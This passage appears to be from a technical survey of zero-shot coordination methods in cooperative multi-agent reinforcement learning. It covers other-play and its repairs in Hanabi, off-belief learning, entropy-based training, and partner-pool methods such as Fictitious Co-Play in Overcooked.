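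Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to reveal both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. For example, if no red card is on the table yet and a player points out a single red card, the partner can guess that it is the red 1, because there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. A stranger could work this out, but agents that train together can also invent codes that no stranger would guess, such as "blue" meaning "play your first card".

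Swapping colours leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so the five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways. Ranks aren't interchangeable, since a 1 must be played before a 2 and the deck has three 1s for every 5. Hu and colleagues used only the colour relabellings.

To train with other-play, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Both agents play the same underlying game, but each sees it under its own labels. If the first agent hints at the colour it sees as blue, the program translates this into the true colour and then into the colour the second agent sees, so the hint still points to the same cards. By the first proposition, relabelling the game for only one player would be enough, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a version that does this.

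If two agents start to use blue as a code for "play your first card", the relabelling means that the sender's blue can reach the receiver as any of the five colours with equal probability. The receiver can then learn nothing from the choice of colour itself. The code no longer improves the score, so training doesn't reinforce it. Because the relabelling affects only what the learning algorithm receives and sends, other-play can run on top of almost any self-play method without changes to the algorithm.

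### Cross-play between AI agents

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a method developed for Hanabi in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019). Agents need to try random actions to discover better ones, but in Hanabi a random action misleads a partner who is trying to interpret it. During training, SAD therefore shows the partner both the action the agent took and the one it currently considers best. After training, the agent stops experimenting, so the two actions are the same.

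Some versions also gave the network an auxiliary task of predicting whether a card is playable, safe to discard or still unknown. This encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal.

The experiment compared SAD alone, SAD with other-play, SAD with the auxiliary task, and SAD with both. Hu and colleagues trained 12 models for each method, using three random seeds for each of four network architectures. The architectures had one or two fully connected layers before the memory layers, with or without a connection that bypassed the memory. Within each method, every pair of models played 10,000 games. As before, the loss in the table is the share of the self-play score lost in cross-play.

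| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Loss | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% | 22.49 |

SAD alone scored nearly perfectly with its training partners but very poorly with other partners. Adding other-play raised its cross-play score by 12.8 points and lowered its self-play score by only 0.04 points. Adding only the auxiliary task raised the cross-play score more, by 15.1 points, although the task doesn't explicitly address symmetries.

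The last column gives the cross-play average without the worst model. Each model takes part in 22 of the 132 cross-play scores, so the worst model's own average can be calculated from the two cross-play averages. The worst model trained with the auxiliary task alone averaged only about half a point with the other 11. The worst trained with SAD and other-play did about as badly, but the worst trained with SAD and both additions averaged about 20. Without the worst models, adding other-play to the auxiliary task gains 1.4 points instead of 4.4, so most of the benefit came from avoiding one very weak model.

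With SAD and other-play, agents with the simplest network architectures cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with larger networks developed different strategies and scored lower. Perhaps the larger networks could learn more elaborate conventions that shuffling the colours does not prevent.

Later retraining gives reason for caution about the size of these gains. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten models per method and found that shuffling the colours lowered cross-play scores. SAD fell from 14.12 to 11.35, and two other Q-learning methods each fell by about 1.6 points. Each score had a standard error of around 0.9, so no single drop is decisive, but all three methods scored lower. Their plain SAD agents also scored 14.12, compared with 2.52 for Hu and colleagues, which left much less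 room for improvement. One possible reason for the different starting scores is that Hu and colleagues mixed four architectures, while Yu and colleagues describe their models as differing only in seed.

Yu and colleagues also paired their other-play agents with ordinary self-play agents from the other methods. Shuffling the colours again lowered the scores, by 1.0 to 2.1 points, with standard errors of only about 0.2. This fits the lever game, where other-play is a poor choice if the partner's designer used self-play.

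Self-play baselines in Hanabi depend heavily on training details. Forkel and colleagues raised the cross-play score of a standard self-play method from 15.45 to 24.45, above that of the 2020 other-play agents, by increasing the reward for randomness in its actions.

The cross-play test is also open to doubt because the models in these experiments come from a single program and not from separate designers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested other-play in another cooperative game, Yokai, with 22 variants of a training program. The variants differed in details such as the network type, the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights. The researchers discarded half of them because their agents played too poorly even with their training partners. Agents from the remaining 11 averaged 4.89 with agents from the same variant and 4.85 with agents from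 different variants, a difference well within the margin of error. Cross-play between seeds was therefore a fair substitute for cross-play between variants in this case. However, all the variants came from one research team, and separate teams might differ in ways that the experiment did not include.

### What the hints meant

To see what conventions the agents had learned, Hu and colleagues recorded how often each action followed each kind of hint over 1,000 self-play games. In one pair of SAD agents, both with excellent self-play scores, the first used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while the second took it to mean "play your second card".

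Other-play removed codes of this kind. The SAD agent trained with other-play that scored best in cross-play used colour hints mainly to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down which card it was before giving a rank hint. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to follow.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reports that agents trained with other-play tend to signal by rank. One agent hints at the rank of a playable card, and its partner plays the card, often without knowing its colour. The researchers called their version "Rank Bot" and also wanted an agent that signalled by colour, but found it hard to produce one through ordinary training. They had to add a shaping reward of 0.25 for each colour hint, train the agent until it stopped improving, and then continue for another 24 hours without the bonus. The results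 still varied between runs. The other-play objective does not explicitly favour rank over colour, but shuffling the colours makes colour hints less useful as a code and does not affect rank hints.

Some secret conventions survived other-play. The worst partner for the best SAD agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this rule, because it treats them all alike, and other-play protects only against conventions that break the symmetries the designer specifies. The rule is still arbitrary, since "fourth card" would have worked as well, and it is disastrous with a partner who uses colour hints to mean "keep this card".

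Before settling on other-play, Hu and colleagues tried several methods that did not use symmetries. Two of these methods trained a sequence of agents, starting with one that acted at random. Each new agent learned to play either with the one before it or with all the earlier ones. After several days of training, none of these agents averaged more than 7 points in cross-play.

They also trained two separate populations of four agents, in which each agent played with the other members of its population. These agents scored about 23.5 within their own population and about 20 with the other one. The second score is higher than the 15.32 for SAD with other-play, but the two aren't directly comparable because the populations had more similar settings than the 12 models did. The two populations used colour hints in different, arbitrary ways, and did well together mainly because they seldom gave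 such hints. In the lever game, a population would fail for the same reason as a single pair, because its members could all settle on one of the nine equal levers.

### Games with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without being told anything about either. The other-play bot was the best in cross-play among the agents with both additions. The self-play bot came from Hu and Foerster's earlier work and was also the best of its group in cross-play. Since some decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each bot.

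| | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games that ended with all lives lost | 45% | 85% |

The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. If the bots were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. The average scores depend on letting teams keep their points after losing all their lives. Under the published rules, the other-play bot could have averaged at most 13.75 and the self-play bot at most 3.75, because only 55 and 15 per cent of their games, respectively, would have scored any points.

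The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed, close to the other-play group's average of 22.07. But the gap between the two bots was 6.6 points when they played with people, so cross-play between similar agents poorly predicted how well they would do with humans.

The test was small, and Hu and colleagues called the results preliminary. Playing each bot once is the right way to test a first meeting, but it gives a noisy estimate and can't show whether people learn to work with the bot. Using non-experts also matters, because experienced players often bring their own conventions. The test compared only two bots, and their training set-ups differed, so other-play may not account for the whole difference in results.

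Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared an other-play bot of the same type with a harder baseline, SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine people played three games with each bot without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and how well they understood their partner. Novices rated the two about equally after their games, while experienced players rated the other-play bot much lower.

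These results suggest that other-play made an agent easier for people to work with than self-play did, but did not make it a partner they liked. Removing arbitrary colour codes does not teach an agent the conventions that people already use. Later tests measure this more directly by using stand-ins for human players. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained these stand-ins on more than 100,000 human games in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*.

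## Repairs to other-play when symmetries are unknown or not enough

Other-play can fail when a game has several incompatible best policies, or when the designer does not know all the game's symmetries. Some repairs add to other-play, while others drop relabelling and discourage arbitrary conventions in other ways.

### Best policies that clash

Treutlein and colleagues illustrate the problem using a two-player, two-round game with two identical levers. In each round, the players simultaneously pull one lever each, earning 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

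The players can only choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time and average 0. After a match, they can both repeat their last pull or both switch to the other lever, and either rule earns 1 in the second round. After a mismatch, they have to choose at random again, because Treutlein and colleagues also treat the two players as interchangeable, which rules out "copy player 1". Both rules therefore have an expected total of 0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Swapping the labels of the levers changes neither rule, so both keep this score under other-play, and both are optimal.

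However, a repeater paired with a switcher has an expected total of −0.5, because whenever they match in the first round, they pull different levers in the second. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents with other-play, the two rules appeared about equally often. Agents from different runs would then average 0, no better than players who pull levers at random throughout.

The clash depends on the details of the game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with three levers in which other-play works well. After a match, both players repeat their choice, because switching would leave two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, both pull the one lever that neither has used.

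Treutlein and colleagues suggest that clashes between best policies, rather than poor training, may also explain why other-play agents lost more than 8 points in cross-play in the first Hanabi experiment.

Their repair adds a tie-break. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores each one, and keeps the policy with the highest score. A neural network with random weights computes the score from the record of a game. Both designers create this network from the same random seed, so they get the same scores. Since they share no labels for the levers, the program first numbers the levers in order of appearance. "Left, left" and "right, right" both become "0, 0", while "left, right" becomes "0, 1". The score can therefore differ between repeating and switching, but it doesn't depend on how the levers are labeled. In two small games, choosing among up to 32 policies this way brought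 cross-play close to the theoretical maximum.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a suitable tie-break is optimal when designers share a learning rule but no labels, but they consider it unsatisfactory for zero-shot coordination. The random network breaks ties arbitrarily, and agreeing on its seed is much like agreeing to keep left. They propose a stricter setting in which designers may share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. A general preference for simple policies might still be allowed, and would justify repeating. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. The test by Wolski and colleagues, which compared variants of one training program, is a partial attempt at this setting.

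In some games, no tie-break selects a sensible policy. Treutlein and colleagues give an example in which one player of a lever game has an extra task in a third round, which makes the players distinguishable. After a first-round mismatch, an optimal other-play policy has one particular player switch levers, because that guarantees a match, but the choice of player is arbitrary. It would be more robust for both players to choose at random, but this scores lower under other-play, so it is never among the optimal policies that a tie-break chooses between.

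### Learning which policies are equivalent

Muglich and colleagues learn relabellings from play instead of requiring a list of the symmetries. They also use a broader kind of symmetry, the "expected return symmetry", which only has to turn each of the best self-play policies into another that is equally good, whereas an ordinary symmetry has to preserve the game's rules and rewards at every step.

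For example, suppose two players can both choose *a* and receive 1 immediately, or both choose *b* and receive 1 a step later. Swapping *a* and *b* preserves the total return but changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry. Other-play that uses only ordinary symmetries therefore does nothing to make the two best policies, "both choose *a*" and "both choose *b*", compatible. Under the broader definition, each is a relabelled copy of the other, so a policy that works with only one of them loses reward in training.

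To find such relabellings, the program first trains a pool of self-play policies and freezes them. It then picks two actions to swap and trains a small network to alter the observations to match. The network's reward is the return the altered policies earn. The frozen policies favour better actions but sometimes take inferior ones, so the relabelling also has to work in situations a perfect player would never reach. Finally, the program runs other-play with the relabellings that preserved the return best.

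In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues simulated five independent designers, each of whom learned 11 approximate relabellings from six self-play policies. Agents trained with these relabellings averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 4.02 for self-play and 8.61 for other-play with all 120 exact colour relabellings. All three groups used the same basic learner, and their self-play scores stayed near 24. Other-play has reached 21.77 in Hanabi with a different network and an auxiliary task, so the size of the gain depends on the training set-up.

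The method depends on a good pool. In Overcooked V2, it raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. It also can't repair other-play in the two-round, two-lever game, since no relabelling of actions and observations turns a repeater into a switcher.

Methods that learn symmetries still require both designers to train on exactly the same game. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this requirement. Each designer sees a slightly wrong version of the game, and the designers share only knowledge of the range of possible games and how the errors arise. The proposed solution is a form of meta-learning that trains agents across many games while showing them only the noisy versions.

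### Building up from a random partner

Another way to avoid arbitrary conventions is to start with a partner that has none. In k-level reasoning, the level-0 agent makes random legal moves, and each higher level learns the best reply to the level below. A random player doesn't favour any colour or lever, so in principle two designers who start from it should arrive at the same policies.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* says that the original other-play researchers tried k-level reasoning as a baseline in Hanabi, without success. The paper reports much better results after changing the training schedule. The usual schedule trains one level for 24 hours, freezes it and moves on to the next. The new schedule trains all levels simultaneously and regularly gives each one the latest version of the level below. At level 5, the cross-play score rose from 17.17 to 22.14.

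The usual schedule works poorly because each agent overfits to the frozen agent below it. Level-5 agents averaged 22.77 with their level-4 training partner, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in about 20 per cent of the games with agents from other runs, compared with 0.4 per cent with their own partner. When all levels trained together, level-5 agents averaged 23.47 with their own partner and 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs. A partner that keeps changing, and that acts nearly at random early on, makes the agent less likely to learn a private code. Adding one more agent, which learned the best reply to all the levels with extra weight on the top two, raised the average cross-play score to 23.29.

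K-level reasoning has a weakness in the guessing game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to guess at random even after she pays to show him the animal. Paying looks pointless to her, so she ends the game instead. By the time Bob's guesses are reliable, the higher levels have begun to use an arbitrary code.

Off-belief learning fixes this by separating the partner's past from its future. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train a policy π₁ as if a fixed reference policy π₀ had chosen all past actions, while π₁ will choose all future ones. The value of a situation is

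*V*(*h*) = E[*V*_π₁(τ)], with τ ~ *B*_π₀(*h*)

Here *h* is what the agent has seen so far. *B*_π₀(*h*) gives the probability, if everyone had followed π₀, of each full history τ, including the cards the agent cannot see. *V*_π₁(τ) is the return from that point on if everyone follows π₁.

Suppose π₀ acts at random. If Bob sees Alice signal "on", he concludes nothing about the animal, because a random player would signal "on" as often for a cat as for a dog. If Alice shows him the animal, he knows what it is regardless of why she showed it. His next action comes from π₁, so Alice can count on him to use that knowledge. She therefore shows him the animal, which loses them 5 points in this version of the game, and they score 10 − 5 = 5. Ten independently trained agents all learned to do this at the first level, and scored 5 with each other as well as with themselves.

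The training rule also has a unique solution in games where players take turns. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on π₀ and the rules of the game. These values determine the last move, which then determines the values at the move before it, and so on back to the start. The rule gives actions of equal value equal probability, so ties need no arbitrary choice. This argument does not cover simultaneous moves. A designer can put the moves in order and hide the first from the second player, but the order may affect the result. Muglich and colleagues point out that off-belief learning fails in the three-lever game for this reason. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so all levers look equally good.

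In Hanabi, the first level of off-belief learning averaged 20.85 in cross-play, almost the same as its self-play score of 20.92. These scores measure how well a team can play using only the literal meaning of hints. The agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. The method then repeats, with the trained policy as the new π₀. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner gave hints as a sensible level-1 player would, so it can infer more from them. Cross-play rose to 23.24 at level 2 and 23.76 at level 4.

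*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* compares these methods, using five training runs for each. The "imitation bot" was trained to copy the moves in 208,974 human games and stands in for human players.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitation bot | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | Symmetries |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 | None |
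| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 | None |
| K-level, with extra best-reply agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 | None |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 | Game simulator |

Other-play is close to the leaders in cross-play but gets about half their score with the imitation bot. Its agents avoid colour codes but still expect partners to use their particular rank hints. The order of the top two methods with the imitation bot is uncertain, because *Off-Belief Learning* reports a score of 16.76 for its level-4 agents in a similar test.

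Off-belief learning needs a simulator because it repeatedly samples a possible hidden hand and simulates play from there. A neural network called the belief model supplies these hands. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) identified a weakness in this step. The belief model learns from games between π₀ players but is used in games between π₁ players. Random π₀ players soon run out of lives, so the training games rarely reach the later stages that a competent team reaches.

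In off-team belief learning, π₁ players generate the situations. The current belief model samples hands the players might hold, π₀ chooses the next action in the game with those hands, and the result becomes training data. In a harder version of Hanabi, with only two lives and no filter on impossible hands, only 83 per cent of the hands sampled by the ordinary model were possible by the end of training, compared with more than 99.5 per cent for the off-team version.

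A companion method, off-team off-belief learning, prepares the policy itself for unfamiliar partners. It pairs the policy with a different player during training, but still interprets that player's actions as if π₀ had taken them. This exposes the policy to a wider range of situations without teaching it the other player's codes. The method reached 24.30 in cross-play, but Forkel and colleagues' own version of ordinary off-belief learning, trained to level 6, also scored 24.30. The gain over 23.76 may come as much from better training as from the off-team partners.

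### Paying for randomness

Forkel and colleagues found a simpler method that scored slightly higher than all of these in Hanabi. Many learning algorithms include a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are, mainly to keep the agent exploring. For one decision, the entropy is −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. Forkel and colleagues made α unusually large and, after training, had the agents always take their most probable action.

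Their example has the same structure as the driving game with the option to pull over. If both players choose *a* or both choose *b*, they score 2. If one chooses *a* and the other *b*, they score −2. If either chooses *c*, they score 1. Suppose each player chooses *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability *q*. Then *a* earns 4(*p* − *q*) more than *b*. Training with the entropy bonus can only settle where an action's probability is proportional to exp(value / α), which requires

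log(*p* / *q*) = 4(*p* − *q*) / α

Equal probabilities for *a* and *b* always satisfy this equation. With a small α, a slight lead for either action grows until both players nearly always choose it, so different runs end up with different conventions. When α is greater than 2(*p* + *q*), a small lead shrinks to zero. Solving for the balanced policy puts this threshold at about 1.1, with *p* and *q* each near 0.27 and *c* near 0.45. Above the threshold, every run gives *c* the highest probability, and agents that take their most probable action score 1 with anyone. In the experiments, the change occurs between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2, consistent with the calculated threshold.

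Forkel and colleagues proved that every fully cooperative game of limited length has such a threshold. Above it, training from any starting point leads to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries even if no one has listed them. The proof covers policies stored as a table and training that follows the exact gradient of the objective. An earlier version of the paper extended the proof to noisy training steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now present the extension as a conjecture.

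In two-player Hanabi, increasing α from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. With three players, the same change raised it from 3.57 to 24.28. With five, an α of 0.08 raised it from 0.32 to 21.27.

The randomness that prevents arbitrary codes can also make the method fail, because it makes useful cooperation look too risky. In the guessing game, suppose α is 8.3 and showing Bob the animal reduces the pair's reward by 3. Bob still acts fairly randomly during training, so even after seeing the animal he names it correctly only about 70 per cent of the time, and the pair earns about 6.6 before the deduction. That leaves 3.6, which is better than ending the game for 1, so Alice learns to show it. If the deduction is 8, showing the animal leaves −1.4, so she learns to end the game instead. Yet once training is over and Bob answers reliably, showing it would earn 10 − 8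 = 2, which is more than the 1 she gets for ending the game.

In Yokai, similarly, the gap between self-play and cross-play closes only when α is too high for agents to learn much. Results in the original Overcooked are mixed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that high-entropy self-play helped in reduced versions of Hanabi but still had very low cross-play scores in two of the more complicated Overcooked kitchens. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in Overcooked could keep improving up to α = 0.5, and that earlier work, including the Rational Policy Gradient paper, had used at most 0.1. The two papers therefore used "high entropy" for quite different amounts of randomness.

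### Agreeing during the game

Preventing arbitrary conventions is not enough when a game offers several equally good choices and no safe alternative. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) isolates this case with a card game. Two agents see the same five cards, with the positions and colours shuffled differently for each agent during training. After seven steps to deliberate, each agent privately picks a card, and they score 1 if their picks match. Other-play agents scored about 0.2, which is chance level, even with their own training partners.

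Their method, Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), adds two things to other-play, both based on attention maps, which show how much weight an agent's network gives to each part of the image. First, each agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra input at every step. Second, training pushes each agent's attention towards the objects its partner will attend to in later steps. An object the partner will attend to in δ steps gets weight η^δ, where η is 0.9 in the card game, so nearer steps count for more. A detector picks out the relevant objects, which keeps the agents from learning to attend to the same patch of background.

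MATE encourages shared attention through an auxiliary loss, an extra error that the learning algorithm reduces alongside its main objective, much like the card-prediction task in the Hanabi experiments. The agent's return still contains only the game's own reward, whereas Lee and colleagues in 2021 used a shaping reward that increased when agents' attention maps were more alike. MATE's loss can still influence behaviour because it changes the network that chooses the actions, and the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover it.

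Attention can help agents that have never met because they don't need a shared code to read it. If one agent's attention map is brightest over a card, its partner can see which card that is. The agents can start by focusing on different cards and converge on one during the seven steps. The choice is still arbitrary, but they make it together during the game instead of separately in training.

MATE agents scored 0.87 with their training partners and 0.82 in cross-play over 48 seeds. Agents trained with Lee and colleagues' reward and MATE agents without other-play scored perfectly with their own partners but only at chance with others. Removing either the partner's map or the auxiliary loss reduced cross-play scores to chance.

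The comparison with other-play is uneven because the other-play agents could not see what their partners were considering. Without labels or any signal between the players, no training method could beat 0.2 in cross-play. The version without the auxiliary loss is a fairer comparison, since it had the signal but never learned to use it. In a foraging game where the agents had to collect each apple together and could see each other move, MATE scored 0.45 in cross-play, compared with 0.23 for ordinary self-play.

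Unlike other-play, MATE also requires agents to read each other's attention maps. This is simple for runs of the same program, but separate teams of designers would have to agree on a format. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners. People do not produce attention maps, so a human partner would need a substitute, such as a camera that tracks where they look.

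## Training one agent against a pool of learned partners in Overcooked

Other-play and the fixes to it are meant to keep arbitrary conventions out of training. Another approach is to train one agent to cope with many partners who follow different conventions. Most of this work uses Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two players cook and serve soup together.

### The rules of Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted the benchmark from a commercial video game. The kitchen is a small grid with onion dispensers, dish dispensers, pots, counters and a serving area. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it. Both then receive a reward of 20. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever it is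 facing. Both players see the whole kitchen, unlike in the later Overcooked V2.

Most experiments use the same five kitchens:

- **Cramped Room** is so small that the players easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each player a separate area, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving.
- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop.
- **Forced Coordination** puts the onions and dishes on one side of a counter and the pots and serving area on the other, so neither player can make soup alone.
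- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop around a counter. Players can carry onions all the way round, but passing them across the counter is faster.

Coordination Ring resembles the driving game. The players can circle in either direction, but they block each other if they go opposite ways.

Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did very well with their training partners but much worse with a network trained to imitate human players. Agents that trained with a separate human imitator did better with the test imitator and, less clearly, with real people. Building an imitator requires recordings of people playing, which are expensive to collect. Partner pools are an attempt to train cooperative agents without those recordings.

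### Why a pool produces a meta-learner

The designer first trains several policies by self-play from different random seeds and freezes their weights. A new agent, the cooperator, then plays each training episode with a partner drawn at random from this pool. It maximises E[*J*(π, ρ)] with ρ ~ *D*, where *D* is now the pool, so it trains on an other-play reward in the broad sense.

Suppose half the partners in the pool circle Coordination Ring clockwise and half anticlockwise. The partners are frozen, so the cooperator has to adjust to them. A cooperator that always circles clockwise gets in the way of half its partners, but one that watches which way its partner sets off and then follows does well with all of them and loses only a few steps.

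The cooperator must use the episode so far to work out which kind of partner it has. A recurrent network can do this because it keeps a summary of earlier steps in memory. Each frozen partner in effect turns the kitchen into a different task, so training across the pool is meta-learning.

*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agents Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) stated this idea explicitly and tested it in a version of the lever game. The game has five levers and lasts 50 rounds, and the players score 1 whenever they pull the same lever. The partner is a script that repeats a pattern of three pulls, such as 1, 4, 5. Pulling at random would score 10 on average, and knowing the pattern from the start would score 50. Charakorn and colleagues gave recurrent agents different extra inputs and paired them with partners whose patterns they had not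 seen in training.

| Extra input at each step | Average score with new partners |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Agent's own last action | 7.8 |
| Last reward | 23.6 |
| Both | 36.2 |

Most reinforcement learning agents use the reward only to update their weights. Here, the reward is also evidence about the partner, because it shows whether the last pull matched. The agent can use this evidence better if it also knows which lever it pulled. A simple method that tries the levers in turn at each of the three places in the pattern would miss twice per place on average before finding the right lever, and so score about 44. The best network had therefore learned to adapt, but less efficiently than it could have.

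The networks also adapted when the partner changed mid-episode, although more slowly than to the first partner. Training with more partners improved their performance with new ones. When the training patterns came from only part of the possible range, training scores held up, but scores with new partners fell sharply. A good training score is therefore not evidence that the pool is broad enough.

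These partners were hand-written scripts, so the experiment used no other-play reward as defined here.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) applied the two-stage approach to Overcooked with learned partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in random seed. It keeps three copies of each: one from before training, one from the point where the agent earned half its final reward, and one from the end. The different seeds are meant to produce different conventions, and the copies to provide different levels of skill. Saving the earlier copies requires no extra training.

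The cooperator was a recurrent network that received its own last action and reward as inputs, like the best agent in the lever experiment. During training, players also earned a shaping reward of 1 for each ingredient they put in a pot.

The table shows the average number of soups served in 540 steps across the five kitchens. The self-play test partners came from new seeds and varied in skill and network design.

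| Test partner | Full pool | Final copies only | Final copies only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled copies cut the score with the human imitator by more than half, even with 32 seeds still in the pool. A cooperator that trains only with experts never meets a partner who dawdles or stands in the way. People do both, and in the later human study they stood still most of the time. The number of seeds mattered less, as the score with the human imitator rose from 8.4 soups with 4 seeds to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

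Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games and earned 10 cents per soup. Teams with the FCP agent served significantly more soups than teams with any of the baseline agents. One baseline came from a group of 32 agents that trained together in random pairs. Training together tends to make agents play alike, so the group offers less variety than 32 separate runs. Another baseline had trained with a human imitator. People preferred the FCP agent to this baseline too, but only narrowly (p = 0.047). The researchers recorded five human games per kitchen and used half the data for the test partner, so the imitator learned from very little data, and a better imitator might have produced a stronger baseline.

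### What a pool can miss

Strouse and colleagues warned that more complex games might require an unrealistically large pool. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Four agents start in the middle of a grid, and each must go to a different goal out of four. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and each self-play run can settle on any of them. FCP agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with FCP agents from other runs.

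Training more partners from different random seeds does not help if every run leaves out the same behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. Self-play agents all learn to make onion soup because they maximise the same reward. A cooperator trained with these agents then spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes.

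Even a varied pool may fail to produce an agent that adapts. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob then either guesses the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes and scores 0. He learns the true number after each round. Each Alice in the pool has her own code for turning numbers into signals.

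If all 24 one-to-one codes are equally common, a Bob who ignores the history can do no better than pass every time and score 0, because a blind guess loses half a point on average. A Bob who learns the code as he goes can pass the first time he sees each of three signals, work out the fourth by elimination, and score about 13. But always passing is much easier to learn, so training can get stuck on that policy. Ni and colleagues found that a single cooperator adapted less well as the pool grew and drifted towards one fixed, general-purpose policy.

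They instead grouped partners who did well together in cross-play and trained a specialist for each group. During play, the program identifies the group the partner most resembles and switches to that group's specialist. In Counter Circuit, increasing the pool from 5 to 75 partners helped the single cooperator, but it helped the specialists more. A cooperator's score therefore depends on what the pool contains and on whether training finds a policy that uses it.

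### Building partners that do not get along

Most research has tried to make the pool more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on existing partners and samples new ones from it. Kang and colleagues penalize partners for approaching randomly chosen states, which forces them to find other ways to do the task. This penalty is a shaping reward that changes which policy is best, but it applies only to the training partners. The final agent trains on the game's own reward.

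In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) treat two conventions as different if they do badly in cross-play. Earlier methods rewarded partners for choosing different actions in the same state, but two cooks can walk to the same pot by different routes and still divide the work identically. Each would work well with the other's partner, so having both in the pool adds little.

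Their method, CoMeDi, adds conventions to the pool one at a time. Each new convention π maximises

*J*(π, π) − α*J*(π, π′) + β*M*(π, π′)

Here π′ is the earlier convention that scores highest when paired with π. The first term rewards π for scoring well when paired with itself, and the second penalises it for scoring well with π′. The third, explained below, prevents cheating. The designer chooses the positive weights α and β.

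In the driving game where either driver can pull over for 0.7, suppose the pool already contains "keep left". With α = 1 and no third term, a second "keep left" scores 1 − 1 = 0, pulling over scores 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and "keep right" scores 1 − 0 = 1. The new convention will therefore be "keep right". The second term is an other-play reward with a minus sign. It makes the pool members bad at cooperating with each other, so the cooperator has more to learn from them.

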